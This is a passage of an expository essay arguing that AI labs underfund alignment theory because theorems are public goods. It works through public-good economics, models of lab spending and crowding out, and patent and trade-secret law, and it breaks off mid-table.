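# Alignment theory as a public good: do AI companies underfund it, and who should pay?

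## The argument and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models. A smaller body of work, alignment theory, uses mathematics and conceptual analysis to produce definitions, proofs and arguments. Once these are published, everyone can use them, including the rivals of whoever paid for the work. Economists have argued for decades that private firms spend too little on research of this kind. If that holds for alignment theory, frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) will leave valuable work undone unless someone else pays for it.

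### Alignment theory and agent theory

Developers train modern AI models instead of writing them line by line. In training, a computer adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model does well on its training tasks. A model that did what its developers wanted in every case they tried can still do something else in a case they never thought of. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describe the usual safety check as looking for dangerous behavior and finding none. They consider this unsatisfactory because a limited set of tests provides little evidence about how a model will behave in the wide variety of situations it encounters after release.

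Alignment theory aims at results that hold for AI systems nobody has built yet. For example, some theorists look for ways to prove that a system's risk stays below a chosen threshold. Experiments, by contrast, produce facts about particular models, which may also hold for similar ones. An experimenter might search a language model's internals for the pattern that corresponds to deception, or deliberately train a simple model to deceive and then check whether standard safety techniques remove the behavior.

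Agent theory is the part of alignment theory that tries to define agency, goals and optimization in general, and to prove things about them. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a chess program or a future AI system. Researchers mostly call the subject agent foundations. Its motive, according to Delaney and colleagues, is that concepts like "intelligence" and "agency" are still fuzzy, and a rigorous account of them might let engineers design AI systems from principles, with some grounds for confidence even in high-stakes situations that leave no room for trial and error. *Agent foundations*, a page on the alignment research website Alignment Forum, lists sample questions, including how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider whole, and how it can reason without knowing everything that its own beliefs imply.

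Another example is whether a system could reliably achieve many different goals with only a large stock of reflexes, or would need some internal picture of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Experiments on one AI model cannot settle this for all systems, since the next may work differently, but a proof can, within its assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proves that such a system must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its training or design.

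Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, describes the work from experience as reading mathematics books, pacing around, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and has never felt that the missing ingredient was an experiment. The powerful agents this work concerns do not exist yet, and Altair thinks existing models do not display the phenomenon that the theory is about. Altair's favorite comparison is with the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out what computing machines can do in general in 1936, and Altair seriously doubts that experiments resolved any of the difficulties along the way. Altair grants that other parts of AI safety can use experiments, because they ask different questions, such as how to interpret existing models.

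### Public goods, spillovers and returns

The economic half of the argument depends on the concept of a public good, one that is both nonrival and nonexcludable. A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents another's, as with a sandwich, and nonrival if a party can use it without leaving less for others. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and nonexcludable if people who have not paid can still use it. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990), a paper on how deliberate research drives economic growth, treats rivalry as a purely technological fact about a good. Excludability depends on both technology and the law, so it can change when either does.

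A good can have one of the two properties without the other. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give the examples of ocean fish, which are rival but nonexcludable, and satellite networks, which are nonrival but excludable. A stable climate is a public good in the full sense. So is a mathematical theorem, which Stiglitz uses as the model case in *Knowledge as a Global Public Good* (1999). A teacher who explains a theorem to a student still knows it afterwards, and once the theorem is in print nobody can stop a stranger from building on it.

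A trained model's weights are also nonrival, since they are a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy compared with the cost of training. But a lab can keep the file on its own machines and sell only the model's answers. Some companies give up this control by publishing their weights. Romer similarly notes that owners of computer programs can protect them through law or encryption. A theorem is harder to sell without disclosing it, because a customer who wants to rely on it will usually want to see the proof, which reveals the whole result.

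Stiglitz describes two problems with selling a theorem. The first is that a theorem is nonexcludable, so it earns no revenue. At any positive price, somebody could profit by obtaining it and undercutting the seller, and competition drives the price to zero. The second is that charging for it would be wasteful even if the seller could, because a theorem is also nonrival. One more user costs nothing, and a price turns away people who would have benefited. But at a price of zero, a market supplies only knowledge that costs nothing to produce.

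A spillover is a benefit from one party's research that goes to others who did not pay for it. Jaffe distinguishes two main kinds in *The Importance of "Spillovers" in the Policy Mission* (1998), a paper about a US program that subsidized industrial research. In a knowledge spillover, someone else uses the knowledge free or for less than it is worth. In a market spillover, customers gain because the innovating firm charges them less than the full value of the improvement. The private return to research is the gain to whoever paid for it, and the social return is the gain to everyone, including the payer. Jaffe calls the difference between them the spillover gap.

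To see why the gap matters, suppose a proof would cost a lab $2 million in salaries and be worth $1.5 million to that lab and $1 million to each of four others. The proof would be worth $5.5 million to the five labs together, well above its cost. But the lab doing the work would lose $500,000, so it declines.

The problem is worse if the other four are competitors. Jaffe observes that when knowledge spills over to firms in an unrelated industry, the firm that paid for it loses nothing. But competitors use the knowledge to improve their own products and take part of the first firm's profit, so the private return falls while the social return rises.

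Jaffe counts only commercial benefits, which leaves out much of the benefit of alignment. People who never buy anything from an AI company would still gain if AI systems misbehaved less often. Blomquist and colleagues apply the public-good argument to AI safety as a whole because companies bear the costs of safety measures themselves and cannot fully capture the benefits. Alignment involves two public goods, the knowledge of how to align a system and the safety that comes from using that knowledge. A lab that applied a useful theorem but kept it secret would make strangers safer without sharing the knowledge with its rivals.

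### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for outside funding of alignment theory runs as follows.

1. Anyone can use a theoretical result at no extra cost.
2. Its producer cannot keep others from using it.
3. Competitors therefore benefit from it.
4. So a firm spends less on it than would be best for everyone.
5. So philanthropy, government or universities must pay.

According to steps 1 and 2, a theoretical result is a public good. The world-model theorem is an example. Cifuentes (2026) extended the published proof in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, working at another organization, Dovetail Research, with money from a British government research agency. Step 3 requires that rival labs in particular can use the result. Delaney and colleagues give one reason to expect this: research into safe AI can also make AI systems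 more capable, so a company that shares it may give away a commercial advantage.

Step 4 depends on how a firm sets its budget. According to Stiglitz, the firm considers its own return and leaves out the benefits to others. The conclusion is that the firm spends too little, though it may still spend a lot.

Step 5 is a claim about remedies, and it does not follow from step 4 alone. Stiglitz explains that when firms cannot capture the value of what they discover, governments can strengthen the discoverer's rights through patents and copyright, or they can pay for the research directly. Stiglitz also notes that mathematical theorems cannot be patented, which favors direct funding. Philanthropists and universities, like governments, can pay for research without having to earn the money back from it. Delaney and colleagues similarly conclude that what they call "safety by design", a category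 that includes agent theory, may progress slowly without funding or effort from outside the companies. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory and experiments outside the labs, are among those who have already acted on a related view.

Step 4 also assumes that the theory is worth having. If agent theory will never help anyone build a safer system, the level of spending that would be best for everyone is close to zero, and no lab is spending too little. People in the field disagree about this. Altair thinks it is the type of research "we have to do to get a good future". In a long reply to Altair's essay, one commenter objects that most mathematics never finds a practical use, and that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a clean formal theory behind it. Another commenter answers that most experiments also come to nothing, and that thinking from first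 principles produced information theory and the Turing machine.

The assumption is easy to overlook because a low budget has two possible explanations. A lab may spend little on agent theory because its rivals would share the gains, or because its managers doubt there will be any. Only the first is the failure that step 4 describes.

### The opposing thesis

The counterargument is that a lab gains enough from hosting theorists (employing them and letting them publish) to pay for them itself. Others may use the theorems, but the lab keeps other benefits. Romer contrasts a design, which any number of factories can use at once, with the ability to add, which belongs to one person who can be in only one place. By the same reasoning, a theorist's skill is rival and excludable even though the published theorems are neither, and the employer has priority in using that skill.

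Delaney and colleagues list three incentives for companies to do safety research in general, and each could apply to theory. A reputation for safety attracts customers and talented staff. Research may help a company comply with regulation. Some safety research also makes the product more useful. For example, training models on human ratings was first developed for safety but turned out to make chatbots much more helpful.

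Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", an actor or set of actors that stands to gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They have states in mind, but a large enough lab might also fit the description.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a lab could fund a theory group purely for its own profit and still fund a smaller one than would be best for everyone. Step 4 would then be true, and the need for outside money would depend on the size of the shortfall. The opposing thesis refutes step 4 only if the lab's own gain justifies about as much theory as the world could use. In a statement on its funding of independent alignment research, OpenAI supports parts of both positions. It says that responsible development requires alignment work "tightly integrated with model building", which favors doing the work inside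 a lab. It also says that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and that independent teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any single organization's plans.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Step 1 is close to true by definition. Understanding a hard proof takes time and training, but Stiglitz treats this as a cost of transmission, so the knowledge itself is still a public good. Step 2 depends on patent and trade-secret law and on what labs publish or hold back. For step 3, the histories of particular theorems can show who used them, and econometric studies use statistical analysis of data on firms and patents to estimate how much of research's value goes to other companies.

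Those studies also bear on step 4 because they compare private and social returns. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reviews such studies and attributes the excess of social over private returns mainly to spillovers. Economic models show the conditions under which a shortfall follows and how large it should be. Counts of the labs' publications show which kinds of safety research they do, but not whether a lab neglects alignment theory because it fears its rivals or because it doubts the theory.

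To assess the opposing thesis, we need studies of companies that have done basic research and what they gained from it. For step 5, we need records of who pays for alignment theory now and some idea of what outside money changes. Jaffe warns that public funds may displace private ones, and a grant adds no theory if a lab would have paid for the work anyway.

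## Economic models: how much theory firms would pay for

In 1954, Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. Richard Nelson explained in 1959 why firms spend too little on basic research, which seeks understanding rather than a particular product, and in 1962 Kenneth Arrow extended the explanation to invention in general. Anyone who knew how much alignment theory was worth, and to whom, could use these results to calculate how far labs' spending would fall short of the right amount. Nobody knows those values, but calculating with invented ones shows which facts about the labs matter most.

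### Why firms underpay for basic research

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stands by most of the 1959 paper. The abstract of *Reflections* repeats the main point that basic research is valuable because it makes later inventions possible, and that the range of those inventions is often large but impossible to predict. A firm that pays for such research therefore can't be sure that it will be able to sell the resulting inventions. In 1959 Nelson expected the main exceptions to be firms with many product lines, since they are more likely to have a use for an unforeseen result. Nelson admits one mistake in the 1959 paper, the assumption that nobody could patent the results of basic research, which people have since done in some fields.

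*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives three reasons why a competitive market invests too little in research: uncertainty, indivisibility and inappropriability.

Uncertainty matters because nobody can predict the results of research from the money and talent that go into it. If investors could insure against failure, they would fund every project with a good enough expected return. But a researcher who is fully insured against failure has little reason to succeed. So firms bear most of the risk themselves and turn down some projects worth doing. Arrow notes a partial exception for large corporations that run many small projects, which in effect insure themselves. For a frontier lab, a few theorists are a small bet, so uncertainty is probably the weakest of the three reasons.

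Nelson later came to think that both early papers treated uncertainty too neatly. They assumed that researchers could assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, when in many cases nobody had even imagined the path the work eventually took. A lab manager trying to estimate the return on agent theory faces a severe form of this problem.

Arrow calls information indivisible because a firm needs a given piece of it only once, however much the firm produces. He concludes, as Stiglitz does about theorems, that charging more than the cost of passing the information on is wasteful.

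Inappropriability means that a seller of information has difficulty capturing its value. Buyers may resell it, and Arrow notes that using information in a product reveals at least part of it. A lab also cannot tell what a proof is worth until it has read the proof and checked whether the assumptions fit its own models, and by then it has the proof without having paid. Arrow suggests that such a buyer might offer the average value of past information of the same kind. For a young field with few practical uses, that average would be low.

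Arrow argues that these problems are worse for basic research because its only customers are other researchers. If someone finds a metal that resists heat, it is hard to charge everyone who uses the metal. It is harder to charge an inventor who tests related metals because of the discovery, and then everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. A result's value as a starting point for further research is also more uncertain, so buyers are more likely to underestimate it. Most agent theory is basic research of this kind, including Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem.

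### Samuelson's rule

To say that firms spend too little, we need to know how much spending would be right. Suppose two people can buy a public good at $1 a unit, and one more unit is worth 70 cents to one of them and 60 cents to the other. Both can use the same unit, unlike a sandwich, so it is worth $1.30 to them together. Both gain if they buy it and each pays less than it is worth to them. They should keep buying until the combined value of one more unit falls to $1.

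A set of lecture notes, *Samuelson's rule for public goods* (2017), derives the rule by making one person as well off as possible while holding the other's well-being fixed, given what the economy can produce. The result is

MRS₁ + MRS₂ = MRT

Here MRS, the marginal rate of substitution, is the amount of private goods a person would give up for one more unit of the public good. MRT, the marginal rate of transformation, is the amount of private goods the economy must give up to make that unit. In money terms, the benefits of one more unit to all users should add up to its cost.

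Voluntary payment does not achieve this. The unit is worth 70 cents to one person and 60 cents to the other, so neither would buy it alone for $1. In general, each payer stops when their own benefit from another dollar falls to a dollar, and ignores the benefit to everyone else.

### A worked example

Suppose that four labs could pay for alignment theory. Let G be the total spending on it from all sources, in millions of dollars. The published results are worth 4√G to each lab and 84√G to everyone else. The square root represents diminishing returns, since quadrupling the spending only doubles the value.

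A lab that acts alone chooses G to maximize 4√G − G. Another dollar of spending brings it 2/√G dollars of benefit, which equals the dollar's cost when G is 4. The other three labs then add nothing, because another dollar would bring each of them no more than it costs. The labs might instead split the 4 in any proportion. In general, a payer whose benefit is k√G stops at (k/2)².

If the four labs decided together, they would take into account their joint benefit of 16√G and spend 64. The benefit to society as a whole is 100√G, so the efficient level of spending under Samuelson's rule is 2,500.

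When the labs spend a total of 4, another dollar spent on theory would bring $1 of benefit to each lab and $21 to everyone else, or $25 altogether. Most of the shortfall therefore arises because the labs don't count the benefit to people outside the industry. If the labs agreed to share costs, spending would rise sixteenfold but would still be under 3 percent of the best amount.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. If the benefits grew with the logarithm of G instead of its square root, the three amounts would be 4, 16 and 100, and the best amount would be 25 times what the labs spend rather than 625 times. The best amount also depends on how the money is raised. Bergstrom (*Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, 1993) points out that Samuelson's rule applies in its simple form only if taxes do not distort the economy. If it cost society $1.25 to raise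 a dollar of tax, the best publicly funded amount in the square-root example would be 1,600.

So far we have assumed that the labs all benefit from theory and don't compete. Now suppose that each lab loses 1√G for each of its three rivals, because better-informed rivals take some of its customers or force it to cut prices. A lab's benefit falls from 4√G to 1√G, and its spending falls from 4 to 0.25. Spending on a joint program would also fall, from 64 to 4, because the four labs together now gain only 4√G. If customers receive the lost profits as lower prices, the benefit to society is still 100√G and the best amount to spend is still 2,500.

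Private benefits lead labs to spend more. A lab that employs theorists may gain benefits that its rivals do not, such as a better reputation or in-house expertise. Ignoring the losses to rivals, suppose these benefits are worth 6√g to a lab that spends g itself. The lab's benefit from another dollar is then 2/√G from the theorems plus 3/√g from the private benefits. With four identical labs, G is 4g, and the two terms add up to 1 when g is 16. Each lab therefore spends 16 and the total is 64, although the theorems are as public as before. Each lab's last dollar brings back 75 cents in private benefits and 25 cents in useful theory.

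Private benefits also make rivalry less important. With them, adding the losses to rivals back into the model cuts total spending by about a third, from 64 to about 42. Without them, the same losses cut spending by fifteen-sixteenths. A lab's budget for theory may therefore depend more on how much it gains from having theorists on its staff than on how much its competitors learn from them.

This example only partly supports the opposing thesis that labs will pay for theory themselves. For the labs to reach 2,500 without help, the private benefit would have to be 48√g, eight times as large as in the example. If a lab's private benefit is a real gain rather than something taken from its rivals, such as a researcher they would otherwise have hired, the socially optimal amount of theory rises from 2,500 to about 3,136.

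A single company that owned all four labs would spend 64, as the cooperating labs do. But Arrow found that monopoly also weakens the incentive to invent, because an invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. If its profits would rise from $10 million to $15 million, the invention is worth $5 million to it. An inventor who licensed a sufficiently large cost reduction to a competitive industry could collect the whole $15 million. Arrow's comparison assumes that the inventor can charge for the idea, however, which is difficult with a theorem. For alignment theory, the gain from no longer helping rivals is probably the larger effect.

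### What outside grants displace

In the version of the example with neither rivalry nor private benefits, the labs stop at a total of 4. If a foundation gives 3 for theory, the labs still want a total of 4, so they spend only 1 and keep the other 3. The grant replaces lab spending and produces no additional theory. A grant of 100 ends lab spending altogether and raises the total to 100, 96 more than before. A grant can displace only what the labs were spending, so if they spend little on theory to begin with, crowding out is a small problem for a large funder.

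*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) gives the general theory. It models people who each divide their money between private consumption and a public good, taking the others' gifts as given. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists the results that startled economists at the time. One is that if a government taxes the givers a fixed sum and spends the money on the public good, private giving falls by the same amount. Another is that the total supply does not depend on how income is distributed among the givers.

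Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) prove a version of the second result in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. A giver can treat what the others give as an addition to their own wealth, and then choose the total they want. Adding up these choices shows that the total depends only on the givers' combined wealth, so moving a dollar from one giver to another doesn't change it. The recipient gives a dollar more, the other gives a dollar less, and everyone consumes what they did before.

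The proof assumes that transfers stay among people who give and are small enough that nobody stops giving. If the money comes from people who were not giving, it makes the givers richer, and they spend part of the gain on the public good, so crowding out is incomplete. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* reports that when people do not know each other's incomes, a dollar of public money can displace less than a dollar of giving, exactly a dollar, or more.

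A household that becomes richer may want more of everything, including public goods, but a company that cares only about profit stops spending once another dollar would bring back only a dollar, however rich it is. The grant of 3 in the four-lab example therefore adds nothing, even though an outside foundation pays for it. To the extent that a lab's managers care about safety for its own sake, they behave more like the household, and a grant would add something.

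Private benefits weaken crowding out much more. The table shows lab spending and total spending, in millions of dollars, when an outside grant pays for theory done outside the labs.

| Outside grant | Labs, no private benefit | Total | Labs, private benefit of 6√g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 51.3 | 151.3 |

With private benefits, the grant of 3 displaces about a quarter of its value in lab spending, and the grant of 100 displaces about an eighth. A theorem proved at a university is as useful to the lab as one proved in-house, but it doesn't improve the lab's reputation or give it an expert on staff. Private benefits alone justify spending of 9 by each lab, so no outside grant would push the labs' combined spending below 36.

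This protection disappears if the grant pays for theorists who work inside the lab. The lab would then receive the private benefits without paying for them, and it could cut its own spending by a dollar for every dollar of the grant. Funders who worry about displacement therefore have a reason to fund theorists outside the lab.

Funders can also pay a share of each dollar instead of a fixed sum. If a funder covered half of all theory spending in the version of the model without private benefits, each lab would pay 50 cents for a dollar's worth of theory. The labs would then want a total of 16 and would pay 8 of it, twice what they paid before. Faias and colleagues cite a related result that when everyone already contributes to a public good, a small matching grant always makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

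### One large payer, or one good attempt

The model gives the four labs equal stakes, but real companies' stakes differ. A lab with a large enough stake would pay regardless of what the others did, making the four a "privileged group" in the sense of Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If one lab has a stake of 10√G, perhaps because it has the most to lose from a scandal, it will spend 25. At that level, another dollar is worth 40 cents to each of the other labs, so they pay nothing and still receive theory worth 20 to each of them.

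Economists find the same pattern in models of voluntary giving. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), another set of lecture notes, explains that when one person is much poorer than another, the richer one may be the only contributor. Faias and colleagues cite James Andreoni's proof that with many potential contributors, only the richest gives.

A lab with a large stake pays for some theory, but the big lab's 25 is about 1 percent of the best amount, which is now 2,809. Only a payer that received all the benefits would spend enough. A government comes closer than a company can. If it counted 42√G, half of the benefit to everyone else, as a benefit to its own citizens, it would spend 441 without help from any other country.

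All these calculations assume that contributions add up, so that four labs spending one unit each accomplish as much as one lab spending four. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods depend only on the largest contribution, and he called them "best shot" goods. His example is a ring of missile batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming warhead. The city is safe if the best shot hits, whether or not the others do.

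Suppose that only the largest single research program counts. This is nearly true of proving a particular theorem, since a second proof adds little. One lab spends 4 and the others spend nothing, as before, but now the labs must settle who pays. The lab that pays nets 4, and each of the others gains 8. If every lab waits for another to go first, nobody proves the theorem. If all four go ahead because each wrongly expects the others to wait, they spend 16 on what one lab could have done for 4.

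Small grants can do harm in this situation. Suppose an outside team receives 3 and the labs cannot add to its budget. A lab that relies on this team gets theory worth 4√3, or about 6.9, for free, while running its own program would leave it with only 4 after costs. So the lab ends its program, and the best program shrinks from 4 to 3. In this example, any grant between 1 and 4 results in less theory than no grant.

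Agent theory as a whole is probably less extreme. It consists of many theorems that build on each other, and nobody knows in advance which approach will work. Arrow argued that this kind of uncertainty makes it important to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as evidence comes in. Four groups trying different approaches are not duplicating each other's work. The case for concentrating money in one place gets stronger as a question becomes better defined.

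### Safety in products

Much of what AI companies spend on safety goes toward making a particular product behave better, not toward proving theorems. Economic models can give the opposite result for this kind of spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about canceling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

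First, the provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every agency's chatbot. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee for access. Next, each agency can do additional safety training with its own data, which improves only its own chatbot. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. More safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Each example the provider trains on does less to prevent accidents than one of an agency's own, because the provider's data are less relevant to booking trips.

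Tsoy finds that the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts these customers as a gain, though the industry as a whole gains nothing from the switch.

The agencies can also spend too much by the broader standard of market welfare, which Tsoy defines as profits plus the benefit that consumers get from the products. They spend more than the welfare-maximizing amount if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2, where m is the number of agencies and γ is the similarity of their products, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for interchangeable. This requires γ above two-thirds when there are four agencies, and it never happens when there are two.

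The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. It bears none of the accident costs in Tsoy's main model, and it profits from safety only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer chatbot. Bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. For example, suppose the agencies pay a subscription, both sides bargain equally well, and an agency's benefit grows with the square root of the amount of safety data the provider supplies. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, the provider supplies a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The agencies would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but they bargain one at a time. The provider has more reason to spend when it has more customers, since the same training earns more fees. If it does so much that the agencies stop their own training, strong competition among them can even lead it to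 spend more than would be best for the industry.

These results depend on several assumptions. The agencies are identical, and using the AI model does not let any of them drive the others out of business. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, which additional training data reduce predictably. Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Most importantly for alignment theory, the main model has only one provider, so no rival lab can learn from its research.

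Competition increases safety spending among Tsoy's agencies, whereas in the four-lab example it reduced spending on theory from 4 to 0.25. The results differ because an agency's safety training improves only its own chatbot and puts its rivals at a disadvantage, while a published theorem helps them. Customers also notice when a chatbot embarrasses them less often, and they will pay for the improvement. They have no such reason to pay for a theorem about systems that do not exist yet, and if the theorem does improve a product, rivals can make the same improvement. A profit-seeking lab could therefore spend generously on the safety of its current products and almost nothing on theory, so its total safety budget is weak evidence about whether it underfunds theory.

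## Legal and documentary evidence: whether a theoretical result can be owned or kept secret

In the four-lab example, every rival could use a published theorem for free. A lab might prevent this by owning the theorem and charging rivals to use it, or by keeping it secret. Patent law doesn't allow a lab to own the theorem itself, though a method built on it can sometimes be patented. Any lab can try to keep a result secret, but secrecy protects some kinds of knowledge better than others.

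### Patents on mathematics

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In exchange, the inventor must publish a description of how it works. A patent's claims define what it covers. The US Supreme Court has long held that nobody can patent a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea, and it treats mathematics as abstract.

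The leading case on algorithms is *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972). Two inventors wanted a patent on a procedure for converting numbers from one computer format to another. For example, it would convert 53 from a digit-by-digit format, with 0101 for the 5 and 0011 for the 3, to the single binary number 110101. The Supreme Court refused the patent because the procedure had no substantial practical use except on a computer, so a patent on that use would in effect have been a patent on the mathematics.

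In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), however, the Court accepted claims on a process for curing rubber in which a computer repeatedly applied a well-known equation to decide when to open the mold. The inventors had claimed a way of making rubber products, and everyone else could still use the equation for other purposes.

US courts now use a two-step test from *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). A court first asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea or another excluded category. If it is, the court asks whether the claim adds an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application. The patents in *Alice* covered using a computer as an intermediary in financial trades, so that neither side bore the risk that the other would fail to pay. The Court considered the use of an intermediary an abstract idea and found nothing inventive in carrying it out on an ordinary computer.

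The world-model theorem would fail this test because it is pure mathematics, and a claim on "using the theorem on a computer" would add no more than the claims in *Alice* did. Copyright doesn't help either, since it protects a paper's wording and leaves readers free to use the ideas.

European law reaches a similar result by statute. Under Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, scientific theories, mathematical methods and computer programs are among the things that do not count as inventions. The exclusion applies to them only "as such", so an inventor can still patent a technical use of mathematics. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, neural networks are abstract mathematics in themselves, but using one in a heart monitor to identify irregular heartbeats counts as a technical purpose, while sorting documents by their text alone does not.

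### A patentable training method

A recent American case, *Ex parte Desjardins*, shows how close to mathematics a patentable invention can be. Foley & Lardner's *From Abstract to Applied* identifies the application as DeepMind's, for a method of training one AI model on several tasks in succession. Models trained this way are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", which means they lose the ability to do an earlier task when they learn a new one.

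According to Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math*, the claimed method starts by training a model on one task and measuring how important each of the model's parameters (its weights) is to that task. Training on the next task then protects the important ones. DeepMind researchers, including Guillaume Desjardins, had published a method of this kind in 2017. In simplified form, it trains the model to minimize

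error on the new task + the sum, over all weights, of importance × (new value − old value)²

Suppose training would move two weights by 0.1 each. If their importance is 10 and 0.1, the penalties for these changes are 0.1 and 0.001, so the model learns the new task mostly by changing the second weight. The researchers justified the penalty using Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century result about how to update probabilities. Nobody can own the theorem, but DeepMind tried to patent a training method based on it.

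An appeals board at the US patent office rejected the claims as abstract. On September 26, 2025, a panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, vacated that rejection. The panel agreed that the claims recited mathematics but found that they applied it to improve how the model itself works, by letting it learn new tasks without losing old ones and by reducing storage and complexity. Squires also argued on policy grounds that "categorically excluding AI innovations" from patents would endanger American leadership in the technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility*.

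The USPTO made the decision precedential that November (*PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, USPTO 2025) and changed its manual for examiners a month later. Kim's *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025) explains that the application must describe the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognize it, and that the claim must include the steps that produce it. It helps an applicant to claim a particular solution rather than only the idea of an outcome. By that standard, an applicant claiming "a method of training a model not to deceive its users" would need to specify the method.

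Kim, the office's deputy commissioner for patents, writes that the changes introduce no new practice, but patent lawyers noticed a difference. Matthew Carey's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (Bloomberg, 2026) calls the change significant and cites *Ex parte Carmody*, in which the appeals board reversed another such rejection in December 2025.

But *Desjardins* did not by itself give DeepMind a patent, because the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New eyes on AI* notes. An invention must be new and not obvious as well as eligible. The courts can also disagree with the patent office. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, also in 2025, the federal appeals court for patents rejected claims that merely applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data, in that case to schedule television broadcasts and live events.

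The distinction between a theorem and a method may matter a good deal for alignment theory. Richens and colleagues accompany their theorem with a procedure for reconstructing an agent's world model from its behavior. A company that turned this procedure into a practical tool for inspecting AI systems might be able to patent the tool. The theorem would remain free to use, so a rival could build a different tool from it. A proof that some safety guarantee is impossible might be just as valuable to a lab, but it would contain little that could be patented.

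Even a valid patent may earn little. A training method leaves few traces in the finished product, so the patent's owner may never learn that a rival is using the method. 许 (2026) quotes two researchers in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on how rarely AI start-ups publish. Nur Ahmed says AI companies often gain little from disclosure, unlike drug companies, which can patent the findings they publish. Mohamed Abdalla gives the example of Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but Abdalla says nobody pays Google for it.

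### Trade secrets and the people who know them

A lab that does not publish a result may instead be able to protect it as a trade secret. US federal law covers scientific and technical information of every kind, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and that it has economic value because others do not know it. The law makes no exception for mathematics, so an unpublished theorem could qualify if it were useful enough to a competitor, though a theorem about systems that nobody has built might not meet the economic value requirement.

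Trade-secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence but allows a rival to discover the same thing independently. This is a serious weakness for mathematics, because anyone with the right idea can find the same proof. Even a rumor that a lab has proved something helps its rivals, because it suggests that the problem is worth attempting.

Employees can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused since 1872 to enforce most contracts that bar employees from working for a competitor. Someone who changes jobs there may not hand over a former employer's secrets, but California courts will not block the move merely because the new job would tempt the employee to use them. Researchers do move between frontier labs. The Information reported in June 2026 that a leading DeepMind researcher was joining OpenAI, and Fortune's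 *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) describes DeepMind as struggling to keep its top researchers.

English law is more favorable to employers because its courts enforce reasonable restrictions on later employment. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that DeepMind had barred some of its British staff from competing work for up to a year, on full pay. A theorist leaving a London lab may therefore have to wait longer to join a rival than one leaving a San Francisco lab.

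A theorist who changes jobs can lawfully bring general skill, and in practice also brings a sense of which approaches failed. Some knowledge spreads without anyone moving. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay based partly on conversations with current and former lab employees, quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The essay adds that this probably helps neighboring labs more than distant ones, such as those in China. Information leaked quickly in older industries too. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals usually learned how a new product or process worked within about a year.

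### How firms protect their research

In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter (1987) surveyed about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business about how they protect what they develop. On a scale from 1 to 7, managers gave patents an average of 3.5 for protecting new production processes, compared with 4.3 for secrecy and 5.1 for lead time (being first). For new products, patents scored 4.3, secrecy 3.6 and lead time 5.4. Secrecy is harder to maintain for a product, which a buyer can take apart, than for a process that stays inside the factory.

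*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial research laboratories. Each laboratory gave the share of its innovations that each method had been effective in protecting. The averages were as follows.

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing ability | 46% | 43% |
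| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
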